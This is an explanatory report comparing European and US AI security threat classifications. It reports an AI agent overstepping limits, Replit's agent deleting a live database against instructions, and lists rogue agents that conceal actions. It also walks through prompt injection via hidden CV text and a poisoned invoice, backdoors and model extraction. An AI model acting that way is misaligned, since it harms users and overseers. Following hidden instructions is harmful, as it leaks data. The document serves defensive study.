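# European and US-origin classifications of AI security threats compared

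## The documents compared and the terms they share

A classification of AI security threats is a published list that sorts the ways an AI system can come to harm, mainly through attacks, into named categories. Ordinary software has had such lists for decades. AI systems needed their own because most of them use machine learning, in which developers do not write the rules for a spam filter or chatbot themselves but have a program (the model) derive them from large amounts of example data. An attacker can therefore tamper with the examples, or exploit the statistical patterns the model learned from them, without changing any code. AI systems also face older threats, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers, and the lists differ in how much they cover these.

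Three European public agencies have published lists of AI security threats: ENISA for the European Union, the BSI in Germany and ANSSI in France. NIST, MITRE and OWASP, which all began in the United States, have also published lists.

### The six publishers

ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency. ComplexDiscovery's *From Taxonomies to Threats?* quotes the agency's mandate as "a high common level of cybersecurity across Europe". ENISA has issued two reports on AI security, *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) and *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021). ENISA's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the second report, names the members of the working group that advises the agency on AI: European Commission departments, the police agency Europol, the European Defence Agency, the standards body ETSI, academics and people from industry. The reports address a similar mix of officials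 and engineers.

*Generative AI Models* (2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), has a narrower audience. Its landing page names companies and public authorities that are considering using generative AI in their work. (Generative AI produces text, images or video; a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, produces text.) The guide is meant to raise basic awareness and give these organisations a starting point for their own risk analysis.

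The guide from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, contains security recommendations for organisations that build or run a generative AI system. The agency's overview page, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, separates three subjects that people often confuse: the security of AI systems, the use of AI to defend computers, and the use of AI to attack them. Threat classifications deal mainly with the security of AI systems.

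The taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, is the most academic of the texts. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) built the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* from an extensive literature review and conversations with specialists. They wrote it for everyone who designs, develops, deploys, evaluates or governs AI systems.

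MITRE is a private non-profit with close ties to the US government; SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* describes it as a federally funded research and development center. MITRE maintains ATLAS, a free public database of what attackers do to AI systems. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older and widely used database of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Its natural readers are security teams that watch networks for intruders or simulate attacks to test them.

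OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation, and volunteers write its lists. Its generative AI branch has more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn and takes money from sponsors such as F5 and WitnessAI, according to a press release by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). Both companies sell security products. Each OWASP list has ten entries and is written for developers, software architects and heads of security.

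None of these six texts is binding. NIST states in a footnote that its guidance is voluntary and does not "have the force or effect of law". The European guides are also recommendations, although public authorities wrote them. A law, contract or tender can refer to any of the six, but the duty then comes from the law or the contract.

Among the US-origin sources, only NIST is a government body, and its taxonomy has an author from the UK's AI Security Institute as well as others from Cisco and Northeastern University. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank sixteen companies for contributions to ATLAS, including Siemens from Germany, Sopra Steria from France and Lloyds Banking Group from Britain. Some of the content of ATLAS may therefore have come from European firms.

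### Editions and dates

OWASP has two relevant lists. The one for language models reached its third edition in August 2026 (OWASP GenAI Security Project, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026). The other covers agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending email or running code. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) announced this second list, which had input from over 100 contributors.

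| Publisher | Document | Editions | New edition in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* | December 2020 | No |
| ENISA | *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* | December 2021 | No |
| BSI | *Generative AI Models* | 2023; 2024; 21 January 2025 | No |
| ANSSI | *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* | April 2024; English version 27 September 2024 | No |
| NIST | *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2) | 4 January 2024; 24 March 2025 | No |
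| MITRE | ATLAS | 2020 under an earlier name; 2021 as ATLAS | Yes, monthly releases |
| OWASP GenAI Security Project | Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2023; 2025; August 2026 | Yes |
| OWASP GenAI Security Project | Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 10 December 2025 | No |

The BSI promises to update its guide continuously, and in November 2025 it added a companion, *Evasion Attacks on LLMs*. *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) describes the companion as advice for organisations that run a ready-made language model. ANSSI's 2026 publications on AI are joint texts with its G7 partners, and its generative AI guide is unchanged. ATLAS changes so often that only a release number identifies the version. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in release 2026.05, which MITRE last modified on 27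 May 2026.

Both ENISA reports came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and before most security people had heard of attacks on chatbots. If a threat appears in OWASP's 2026 list but not in ENISA's 2020 list, the age of ENISA's list is a much more likely explanation than a difference between European and American thinking.

### The basic attacks

*Evasion* means altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In the standard example, an attacker slightly changes the surface of a stop sign so that a car's camera software reads it as a speed limit sign, though a human driver still sees a stop sign. The attacker doesn't change the model, but exploits the boundary it learned between classes.

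In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model itself, so that the model later misbehaves. Many spam filters learn from the messages that users mark as junk or as wanted, so a spammer with enough accounts can mark advertisements as wanted until the filter lets them through. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attack on spam classification to 2008. In a more public case in 2016, users fed coordinated abuse to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day.

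A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, and poisoning is one common way to plant it. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a small white square to a training set, all labelled as speed limits. The model reads ordinary stop signs correctly and passes its tests, but it fails when the attacker puts a white square sticker on a sign. Planting the backdoor usually requires access to the training data, which an evasion attack on the same sign would not need.

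*Prompt injection* is the attack specific to language models. An application combines the developer's instructions, the user's question and perhaps a document or web page into a single text, and the model cannot reliably tell which words carry authority. Vassilev and colleagues base their definition on this joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. In direct prompt injection the attacker types the instruction into the chat, while in indirect prompt injection the instruction is in material that the model reads. For example, a job applicant might write "recommend this candidate" in white letters on the white background of a CV. The recruiter would not see the line, but their AI assistant would read it and may follow it.

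The BSI's 2025 companion guide uses "evasion attack" for malicious instructions hidden in websites, emails or code files, according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. Most American texts would call that indirect prompt injection, and NIST's taxonomy uses "evasion" for different attacks. The German usage is logical, since in both kinds of attack the attacker manipulates the input to a finished model. In a 2023 statement to the German parliament, the BSI had already put the two under one heading, hidden inputs with manipulative intent.

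*Membership inference* means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. If a hospital trains a model only on the records of patients with HIV, for example, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Models often give more confident answers on records they were trained on than on new ones, so an outsider who already has some of a neighbour's medical details can submit them, look at the model's confidence, and make a good guess at whether the neighbour was one of those patients.

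In *model extraction*, an attacker copies a model, or its parameters (the numbers set during training), by sending it queries. A competitor could put a million sentences through a paid translation service and train a rival product on the answers. An attacker can also use the copy to prepare attacks on the original. In 2020 Microsoft's own test attackers queried an internal model that allotted cloud computing resources until they could build a working replica. They searched the replica for inputs it mishandled, then used those inputs to make the original approve requests it should have refused. CyberDefenders use the case to show how extraction leads to evasion.

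*Denial of service* is the simplest of the seven. The attacker keeps a system so busy that nobody else can use it, for example by running a script that sends a shop's chatbot enormous questions all night. With AI, an attacker can also craft inputs that force a model to do far more computation than usual, and the owner often pays for every answer. OWASP calls this category "unbounded consumption", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* says it covers ruinous bills and the cloning of models as well as outages. OWASP's entry therefore partly covers model extraction, although a newcomer would expect it to be about crashed servers.

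### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security specialists have long classified harm by which of three properties a system loses. *Confidentiality* means only people with permission can see the information. *Integrity* means the data and system stay free of unauthorised changes, so users can trust the results. *Availability* means the system works when its users need it.

Membership inference and model extraction break confidentiality, evasion and backdoors break integrity, and denial of service breaks availability. Other attacks can break more than one of these properties. Poisoning can make a model wrong in one chosen case, which breaks integrity, or so bad in general that it is useless, which amounts to a loss of availability. Indirect prompt injection can break any of the three, depending on what the hidden text tells the model to do, so NIST's index lists it three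 times.

NIST also replaces the traditional security term "confidentiality" with "privacy". Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers in this field use "privacy" both for secrets about the model, such as its parameters, and for personal details that its answers may expose. Stealing a company's model therefore counts as a "privacy compromise" in NIST's sense even when it reveals nothing about any person, whereas European data protection law covers only data about people.

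### Threat, technique, vulnerability, risk, asset, control

A firm might give its staff a chatbot that answers questions from the company's files, which include a folder of salaries. That folder is an *asset*, something of value that needs protection, and so are the model and the chatbot service.

A *threat* is something that could harm an asset. In this example, the harm is that someone who should not see the salaries does. If a rival causes this on purpose, the threat is adversarial. A clerk could cause the same harm by accident, by saving the salary file in the wrong folder, so that the chatbot quotes it to anyone who asks. Much of the disagreement between the lists is about whether to include such accidents. NIST's taxonomy leaves out failures without an attacker, while one of OWASP's ten entries is misinformation, which a model can produce on its own.

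A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets the harm happen. The chatbot has at least two, since the model may follow instructions it finds in a document and the search function can open files that the user isn't authorised to see. A *technique* is a way of carrying out a step of an attack, such as hiding an instruction in a supplier's invoice that will be stored with the company's files. An *attack* is a specific occasion on which someone does this. For example, an invoice with a hidden instruction arrives, an accountant asks the chatbot to summarise it, and the chatbot adds a link that carries the salary figures to an outside server.

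*Risk* adds how likely the event is and how bad it would be. A bank and a small firm with no interesting secrets can have the same vulnerabilities and still face very different risks. Assessing risk takes considerable judgement, as OWASP's 2026 list shows. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, although it would not have made the top ten by the raw number of recorded incidents. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend against it heavily, so few clear cases reach the public databases. That may well be right, but the incident count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger.

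A *control* is a measure that prevents, detects or limits the harm. For example, the firm could restrict the chatbot's search to files the user already has permission to open. The model might still follow the hidden instruction, but an accountant without access to the salaries could no longer leak them by accident.

Threat modelling, the usual exercise for securing a system, links these terms in a fixed order. *Security threat modeling for AI-based systems*, from the EU-funded research project SPATIAL, describes listing the assets first, then looking for the threats to each and the vulnerabilities that would let an attack succeed. The six publishers cover different parts of this process. ENISA's 2020 report has one taxonomy for assets and another for threats. Its 2021 report matches threats and vulnerabilities to "techniques", meaning machine learning methods rather than an attacker's actions.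 NIST classifies attacks, ATLAS classifies attackers' techniques, and OWASP ranks risks by priority. The BSI describes risks together with countermeasures, and ANSSI recommends controls.

Counting entries is therefore of little use in comparing the lists. ATLAS could list the poisoned invoice as a technique while ANSSI's guide only advises limiting what the chatbot can reach, and both would cover it.

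## How NIST, MITRE and OWASP sort threats

### NIST: type, stage, goal, capability and knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks along five dimensions. The first is the type of AI, which is either generative or predictive. Predictive AI sorts or forecasts, as a spam filter does. Each type has its own chapter because attackers use different methods against them. The main attacks on predictive AI are evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy. The main attacks on generative AI are poisoning and prompt injection, both direct and indirect. The chapter on predictive AI was still relevant in March 2025 because most industrial AI was predictive.

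For predictive AI, the *stage* of an attack is either training or deployment. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker tampers with the training data, its labels, the model's parameters or the training code. Evasion and privacy attacks happen during deployment.

The attacker's *goal* is to break one of the three traditional security properties. NIST names the results *availability breakdown*, *integrity violation* and *privacy compromise*.

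With generative AI, attackers can have a fourth goal, *misuse enablement*, which means getting around the restrictions an owner has placed on a model. For example, someone might trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent. The three older goals don't fit this case well, because the service keeps running, no private record leaks, and the answer may be accurate.

NIST lists six *capabilities*. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at deployment, or only be able to send queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, because the attacker can add training examples but can't choose their labels. Capabilities help to separate attacks that look alike. A spammer who can label advertisements as wanted mail is carrying out ordinary poisoning. If someone else assigns the labels, the spammer has to write messages that mislead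 the filter even with correct labels, which is *clean-label* poisoning. Backdoors usually require control of both the training data and the inputs at deployment.

An attacker's *knowledge* has three levels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses it as any customer would. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to test a defence against the worst case.

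A case from 2019 shows how the dimensions work together. Researchers noticed that an email filter from the security company Proofpoint wrote its model's scores into email headers. They sent many emails through the filter and used the scores to train a copy of the model. They then used the copy to work out how to word a malicious email so that the real filter would give it a good score.

| Dimension | Choices in NIST's taxonomy | The Proofpoint case |
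|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Predictive; generative | Predictive, since the model scores emails |
| Stage | Training; deployment | Deployment, since customers were already using the filter |
| Goal | Availability; integrity; privacy; for generative AI also misuse | Integrity, since the filter passes emails it should stop |
| Capability | Training data; model; inputs; source code; label limit; queries | Queries and control of the inputs |
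| Knowledge | White-box; gray-box; black-box | Black-box, since the researchers saw only scores |

The result is black-box evasion (NISTAML.025). The researchers also copied the model, which is model extraction (NISTAML.031), a privacy attack. NIST classifies attacks one at a time, so this incident needs two index numbers. The chapter on evasion explains how attackers use substitute models, but the numbers alone don't show that the copying made the evasion possible.

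The index assigns its 23 distinct attack numbers inconsistently. Prompt injection has one number, NISTAML.018, which appears under all four goals for generative AI, while model poisoning has three, one each under availability, integrity and supply chain. The supply chain heading also breaks the sorting rule, because it names a route into the system and every other heading names a goal. An organisation that counts incidents by NIST number should first decide how to treat these cases.

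Vassilev and colleagues deliberately limit their taxonomy. They leave attacks on the platforms that run a model to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, so theirs may not cover the theft of a model using an administrator's password. They also give no advice on how much risk an organisation should accept.

NIST's 2023 edition, published in January 2024, called the fourth goal "abuse". The 2025 edition renamed the goal, added a numbered index, reorganised the chapter on generative AI and gave agent security its own section. It still lists "abuse" as a keyword.

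NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the March 2025 edition on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. It also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI". The dimensions are still stage, goal, capability and knowledge, alongside the type of machine learning. The 2025 edition remains current until NIST finishes the draft.

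### ATLAS: what the attacker does at each step

ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A *tactic* is the attacker's goal at some point in the attack, such as gaining a first foothold in a network. A *technique* is one way of achieving that goal. A *mitigation* is a control, and a *case study* describes one incident as a sequence of techniques. MITRE arranges the tactics as columns in a table called the matrix and lists the techniques under each.

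ATLAS takes its layout and most of its columns, called tactics, from ATT&CK. MITRE (2021) launched ATLAS with 16 tactics, 14 of them from ATT&CK, and CyberDefenders gives the same split for the 2026.05 release. The ATT&CK tactics matter because many attackers reach a model as they would any other target, for instance by stealing an employee's password and then moving through the company's network.

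ATLAS adds two tactics, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers how much access the attacker gets to the model, from sending it questions to having its parameters. AI Attack Staging covers preparing the attack, such as by training a copy of the model or building a backdoor.

MITRE's case studies include the Proofpoint case. The researchers first notice the scores in the email headers, which belongs to the tactic Discovery. They then send emails through the filter to collect more scores, which is AI Model Access. Next, they train a copy of the filter and search it for wording that earns a good score. Both steps are AI Attack Staging. The last step, getting a malicious email past the real filter, fits Defense Evasion, the tactic for avoiding security controls.

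Most of the 16 columns are empty in this case. The researchers stole no passwords and never entered Proofpoint's network, so there is nothing to put under Initial Access or Lateral Movement. But ATLAS keeps the events in order, so a defender can see that removing the scores from the headers would have interrupted the attack before the researchers had a copy to work with.

ATLAS has grown quickly:

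| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | not stated | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

The figures for September 2025 come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Most of those for May 2026 come from CyberDefenders, and the number of mitigations comes from EC-Council, a training company. EC-Council counts 170 techniques in ATLAS because it includes sub-techniques (narrower versions of a technique).

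This growth is poor evidence that attacks are multiplying at the same rate. Cunningham and Dotter credit more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies to a project that MITRE and its member companies began in 2024 to expand ATLAS. Many of the additions may describe attacks that people already knew about but had not yet written up in MITRE's format.

Outsiders can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies through the ATLAS website. According to MITRE's description of its data files, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the site checks uploaded case studies against a fixed format. This check can find a missing field, but someone still has to judge the evidence that the incident happened.

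Since September 2025, each ATLAS technique has carried one of three maturity levels. *Feasible* means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. *Demonstrated* means it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and *realized* means a real attacker has used it in an incident. The levels are useful because ATLAS accepts research findings, whereas ATT&CK mainly records what real intruders have done. A security team short of time can filter the matrix and start with the realized techniques.

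The two databases no longer divide neatly into ATT&CK for computers and ATLAS for models. Version 20 of ATT&CK, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026, added AI-focused techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). They include prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents, as 三村 (2026) reports in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*.

### OWASP: ten entries in order of priority

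The OWASP list for language models changed more in August 2026 than its top two places suggest. These are its current entries, with their ranks in the 2025 edition:

| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text from a user or document changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals confidential data |
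| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | An outside model, dataset or component brings in a flaw |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the training data or the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests run up huge costs, block the service or copy the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A person or program acts on a false but believable answer |
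| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract instructions and other text that the application shows only to the model |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index that finds documents for the model has security flaws |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it |

Entry 8 was "system prompt leakage" in 2025. OWASP has since widened it to cover everything an application gives the model without showing the user, including descriptions of its tools. Readers can easily find the old list instead of the new one, because OWASP's main project page still showed the 2025 entries when DeepStrike, a security testing company, checked it in November 2026.

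The entries in OWASP's list are of different kinds. Prompt injection is an attack, improper output handling is a vulnerability, and sensitive information disclosure is a harm. The poisoned invoice that makes a chatbot leak salaries could fall under three entries, since the attacker injects a prompt, the chatbot has too much access, and confidential data gets out. This overlap would be a fault in a taxonomy meant to give every attack one place, but it matters less in a list of priorities, where a developer can work through all ten entries.

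In earlier editions, OWASP chose and ranked entries by practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and an AI harms database. Its software sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders told ReversingLabs that one noisy year of data should not outweigh the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

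These weights strongly affect the ranking. Suppose each entry had one score out of ten from the vote and another from the incident record. An entry with 10 from the vote and 0 from the record would finish on 7.5, ahead of one with 3 from the vote and 9 from the record, on 4.5. If the weights were reversed, the first entry would finish on 2.5 and the second on 7.5. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, so it probably ranks first because the vote counts for more.

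By contrast, voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident record. This was the widest gap on the list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) illustrates the danger with a code review assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent report. An engineer then spends three hours looking for the flaw. Invicti, which sells security testing tools, considers misinformation's seventh place too low.

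Both sources of evidence are biased. Practitioners vote on what worries them, and they had already seen prompt injection ranked first in every earlier edition. Public databases contain only the incidents that someone chose to report. An incident with several causes also has to be assigned to a category, and choosing between "prompt injection" and "excessive agency" can change the totals for both. The agreement between the votes and the incident data on sensitive information disclosure is therefore better evidence than either alone.

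Readers also can't tell from a rank how far apart two entries are or whether a risk is growing. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth while OWASP widened its definition. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because the others had become more urgent. Unbounded consumption climbed the most, four places, partly because a single request to an agent can now set off dozens or hundreds of operations that the owner pays for. A firm whose chatbot has a fixed monthly budget and no tools could reasonably put excessive agency and unbounded consumption near the bottom of its own list.

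OWASP's language-model list treats the model as one component of an application, while its agent list treats the model as an actor in its own right. The entries and incidents below come from *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

| Code | Entry | What goes wrong | Incident named |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak |
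| ASI02 | Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent exceed its role | None |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A component that the agent loads while running is malicious | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT |
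| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False material in memory changes later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One false signal spreads through linked systems | None |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation wins approval for a harmful act | None |
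| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent conceals its actions or pursues its own course | Replit |

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database although the user had told it to change nothing. No attacker was involved, so the incident has no obvious place in NIST's taxonomy or ATLAS.

OWASP worked on the agent list for over a year, and a board of outside experts reviewed it. For its 2026 language-model list, OWASP weighted votes against incidents, but its announcements don't mention doing so for the agent list. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the risks "are not theoretical", but they name an incident for only six of the ten. The other four are plausible, and some may have occurred since, but the announcement gives less support for them.

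The board's members included Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy, and Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity. MITRE had worked with Zenity on the agent techniques it added to ATLAS in September 2025, which include poisoning an agent's memory. OWASP also lists memory poisoning, and some of the same people may have contributed to both entries. The agreement helps anyone translating between the lists, but it isn't independent confirmation that the threat is important.

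The OWASP AI Exchange is separate from both lists. The software security specialist Rob van der Veer started this free online guide, and its contributors revise it continuously. It covers both predictive and generative AI and pairs threats with controls. It groups threats by when and how the attacker reaches the system: through normal use of the model, during development, or through conventional attacks on the running application. The guide has no ranking and no limit of ten entries, so the meaning of a claim that a threat is "in OWASP" depends on the document.

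### What each rule makes easy and hard

NIST's dimensions suit researchers and standards writers. Two laboratories that both claim to have defended a model against evasion can use them to check whether they assumed the same attacker knowledge and capabilities. Otherwise their results are hard to compare. Vassilev and colleagues note that the field has a history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks.

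The taxonomy is harder for practitioners to use because it reflects what researchers have studied. Vassilev and colleagues themselves cite evidence that this differs from what attackers do. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images, and none had used the mathematical optimisation that fills much of the research literature. NIST's number for evasion covers both simple and sophisticated attacks, so it gives a company little help in deciding which to prepare for. There is good reason to study sophisticated attacks, since a system built for the worst case should also stop weaker attackers, but a company with a small budget still needs to know which attacks it is likely to face.

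ATLAS is better suited to people who detect attacks and to *red teams*, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. CyberDefenders point out that most security teams keep no record of queries to their models, so they would miss someone copying a model through thousands of questions. Teams can find such gaps by working through the ATLAS matrix. MITRE also used ATLAS to study attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous supervision. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team mapped the incidents to techniques and looked for "chokepoints", the techniques that attackers rely on. A control at a chokepoint can stop several different attacks.

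The consultancy Thoughtworks makes a broader case for ATLAS, arguing in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. But teams can also treat a matrix as a checklist. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, where Sundar directs research, studied 144 detection rules for Windows and concluded that matching rules to ATT&CK techniques doesn't by itself show how deep or good the detection is. ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK, so a company that reports "coverage" of 80 techniques may have weak detection for many of them.

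Another criticism is that descriptions of ATLAS often call its case studies real-world attacks. Vassilev and colleagues stress that several of them, including the Proofpoint case, were demonstrations by researchers and led to no attacks in the wild. The maturity levels partly address this criticism if readers use them, but they apply to techniques rather than case studies, so the count of 57 case studies still includes both demonstrations and crimes.

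OWASP's lists are the easiest for developers to use. They are short, and each entry comes with advice. The 2026 edition's general recommendation is to assume that someone will fool the model and to limit the damage it can do when that happens. A programmer can act on this without knowing what a white-box attack is. But threats outside the top ten get little attention, and the ranking may seem more exact than the evidence allows.

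Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, has objected to the rise of excessive agency to third place. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security flaws, so restricting it could leave an organisation less secure. In the same article, Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth defends OWASP's approach. He argues that nobody can guarantee a model won't be fooled, but a developer can set firm rules about what it may reach. Hayes has the stronger case for most current applications, because an attacker who takes over an agent also gains whatever freedom its owner gave it. Maccherone's objection is mainly to the remedy, and it gives little reason to change the ranking, because an agent with broad permissions can do serious damage whichever remedy one prefers.

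OWASP's 2026 language-model list has an appendix that matches its ten entries to nine other frameworks and states which version of each it used. According to Invicti, these include ATLAS, ATT&CK and two NIST documents on managing AI risk. NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy is not among the nine, so the appendix links OWASP's "prompt injection" to the matching ATLAS techniques but not to the corresponding NIST entry, NISTAML.018.

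## How ENISA, the BSI and ANSSI sort threats

### ENISA's 2020 report: assets first

NIST and MITRE both start from the attacker, whereas ENISA, in its 2020 report, starts from what an organisation owns or depends on and works out what could go wrong with each item. The method has five steps. Suppose a hospital is building a model that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious.

1. *Objectives.* The hospital decides which security properties the system needs. Integrity comes first here, because a wrong result could delay cancer treatment.
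2. *Survey.* It maps the system's parts and their links to each other and to outside systems, such as the company that stores the photographs.
3. *Assets.* It picks out the parts that most need protection, including the photographs that doctors have labelled for training.
4. *Threats.* For each asset, it lists what could stop the system from meeting the objectives. For instance, someone could change the labels.
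5. *Vulnerabilities.* It checks, usually against known attacks, whether the system is open to each threat. A labelling tool that lets one person change a label without a second check would be a vulnerability.

ENISA works through the first four steps for AI in general. It leaves most of the fifth to later reports, because vulnerabilities depend on how an organisation uses its system.

The six asset classes are data, models, actors, processes, environment and tools, and artefacts. "Actors" are people and companies, from data scientists to cloud providers. In the entry on insider threats, for example, the affected asset is the designer or developer who leaks the data. "Artefacts" are mostly documents and settings, such as lists of who may open which file, but also include the business model behind the system.

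For each threat, ENISA states which asset classes it affects and whether it endangers confidentiality, integrity or availability. ENISA then derives ten further properties from these three by fixed rules. For instance, a loss of integrity may affect accountability, and a loss of integrity and availability may affect robustness. Some of the rules are too broad to be useful. Any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability may also affect transparency, explainability and the protection of personal data, so these last three properties apply to every threat on the list, including a flood in a data centre.

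ENISA sorts the threats themselves into eight categories by cause:

| Category | What it covers | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious activity | Deliberate acts to steal, alter or destroy a target | 39 | Data poisoning |
| Eavesdropping, interception and hijacking | Listening to, interrupting or taking over a communication | 5 | Theft of data in transit |
| Physical attack | Destroying, stealing or gaining access to equipment | 5 | Wrecking the servers |
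| Unintentional damage | Harm that someone causes by mistake | 19 | Misconfiguring the system |
| Failures or malfunctions | Equipment or software that doesn't work properly | 15 | Too little computing power |
| Outages | Unexpected loss of a service | 2 | A network going down |
| Disasters | Accidents and natural catastrophes | 2 | An earthquake |
| Legal | Legal action by others, and breaches of law or contract | 9 | A supplier breaking its service agreement |

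ENISA counts 74 threats, but the table has 96 entries because 21 threats appear in two or three categories. The first three categories cover deliberate acts and contain 49 entries. The other five contain 47 entries, almost half the total, and cover threats that can occur without an attacker.

ENISA lists some threats three times, for example "label manipulation or weak labelling". The affected assets are data and processes each time, but the properties at risk differ. Under malicious activity, an attacker looks for the most vulnerable labels and changes them, and ENISA lists integrity and availability. Under unintentional damage, careless labelling can have the same effect, but ENISA lists only availability. Under failures, it lists integrity and confidentiality.

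The hospital would struggle to explain these differences. A wrong label can make the model misclassify moles no matter who added it, so integrity should be at risk in all three cases. It is also hard to see how a wrong label would reveal a secret. The entry under failures even repeats the description of the attacker word for word.

Matching ENISA's list to another requires reading the descriptions as well as the titles, because some familiar attacks are hard to find by title. ENISA spreads evasion over at least four entries: adversarial examples, misclassification based on adversarial examples, the transferability of adversarial attacks, and "White-box, targeted or non-targeted". NIST treats white-box access as a level of attacker knowledge, which can accompany many attacks. Membership inference has no entry under that name, and ENISA describes it under "elevation of privilege", which in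 ordinary computer security means gaining more permissions than one should have.

ENISA also did not assess the likelihood or impact of the threats on its list, leaving that to later studies of particular sectors. It covers cloud services, networks and sensors only briefly because it has separate reports on them.

### ENISA's later work

ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) covers the missing fifth step. It first classifies algorithms (40 of them, according to the trade news service Knowledgespeak) by the kind of data they handle and the way they learn. It then identifies threats, matches vulnerabilities to them and recommends controls. An annex shows which control addresses which threat.

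The 2020 report dealt with everything around an AI system, including its staff, contracts and buildings. The second report is narrower, concentrating on machine learning techniques, but more practical. The hospital could start from the type of algorithm in its mole classifier, find the threats to it and the weaknesses that let them succeed, and then get a list of measures to take.

Choosing among those controls can be difficult because some may reduce the system's performance, which ENISA identified as one of the challenges. For example, a defence that makes the mole classifier harder to fool might also make it miss more real cancers. Even with a list that matches threats to controls, the hospital has to decide how much accuracy it would give up for protection against an attack that may never happen.

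ENISA has since moved from general lists to guidance for particular settings. The European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity* lists a multilayer framework of good security practice for AI and two case studies, one on diagnosis from medical images and one on forecasting electricity demand. The case studies begin the sector work that the 2020 report put off. They continue the earlier reports, so the 2020 list is still the one to compare with NIST's index or OWASP's top ten.

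### The BSI: ordinary use, misuse and attacks

The current version of the BSI guide describes 28 risks of generative AI and 20 countermeasures. It sorts the risks mainly by what the model's user is trying to do.

| Group | Risks | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
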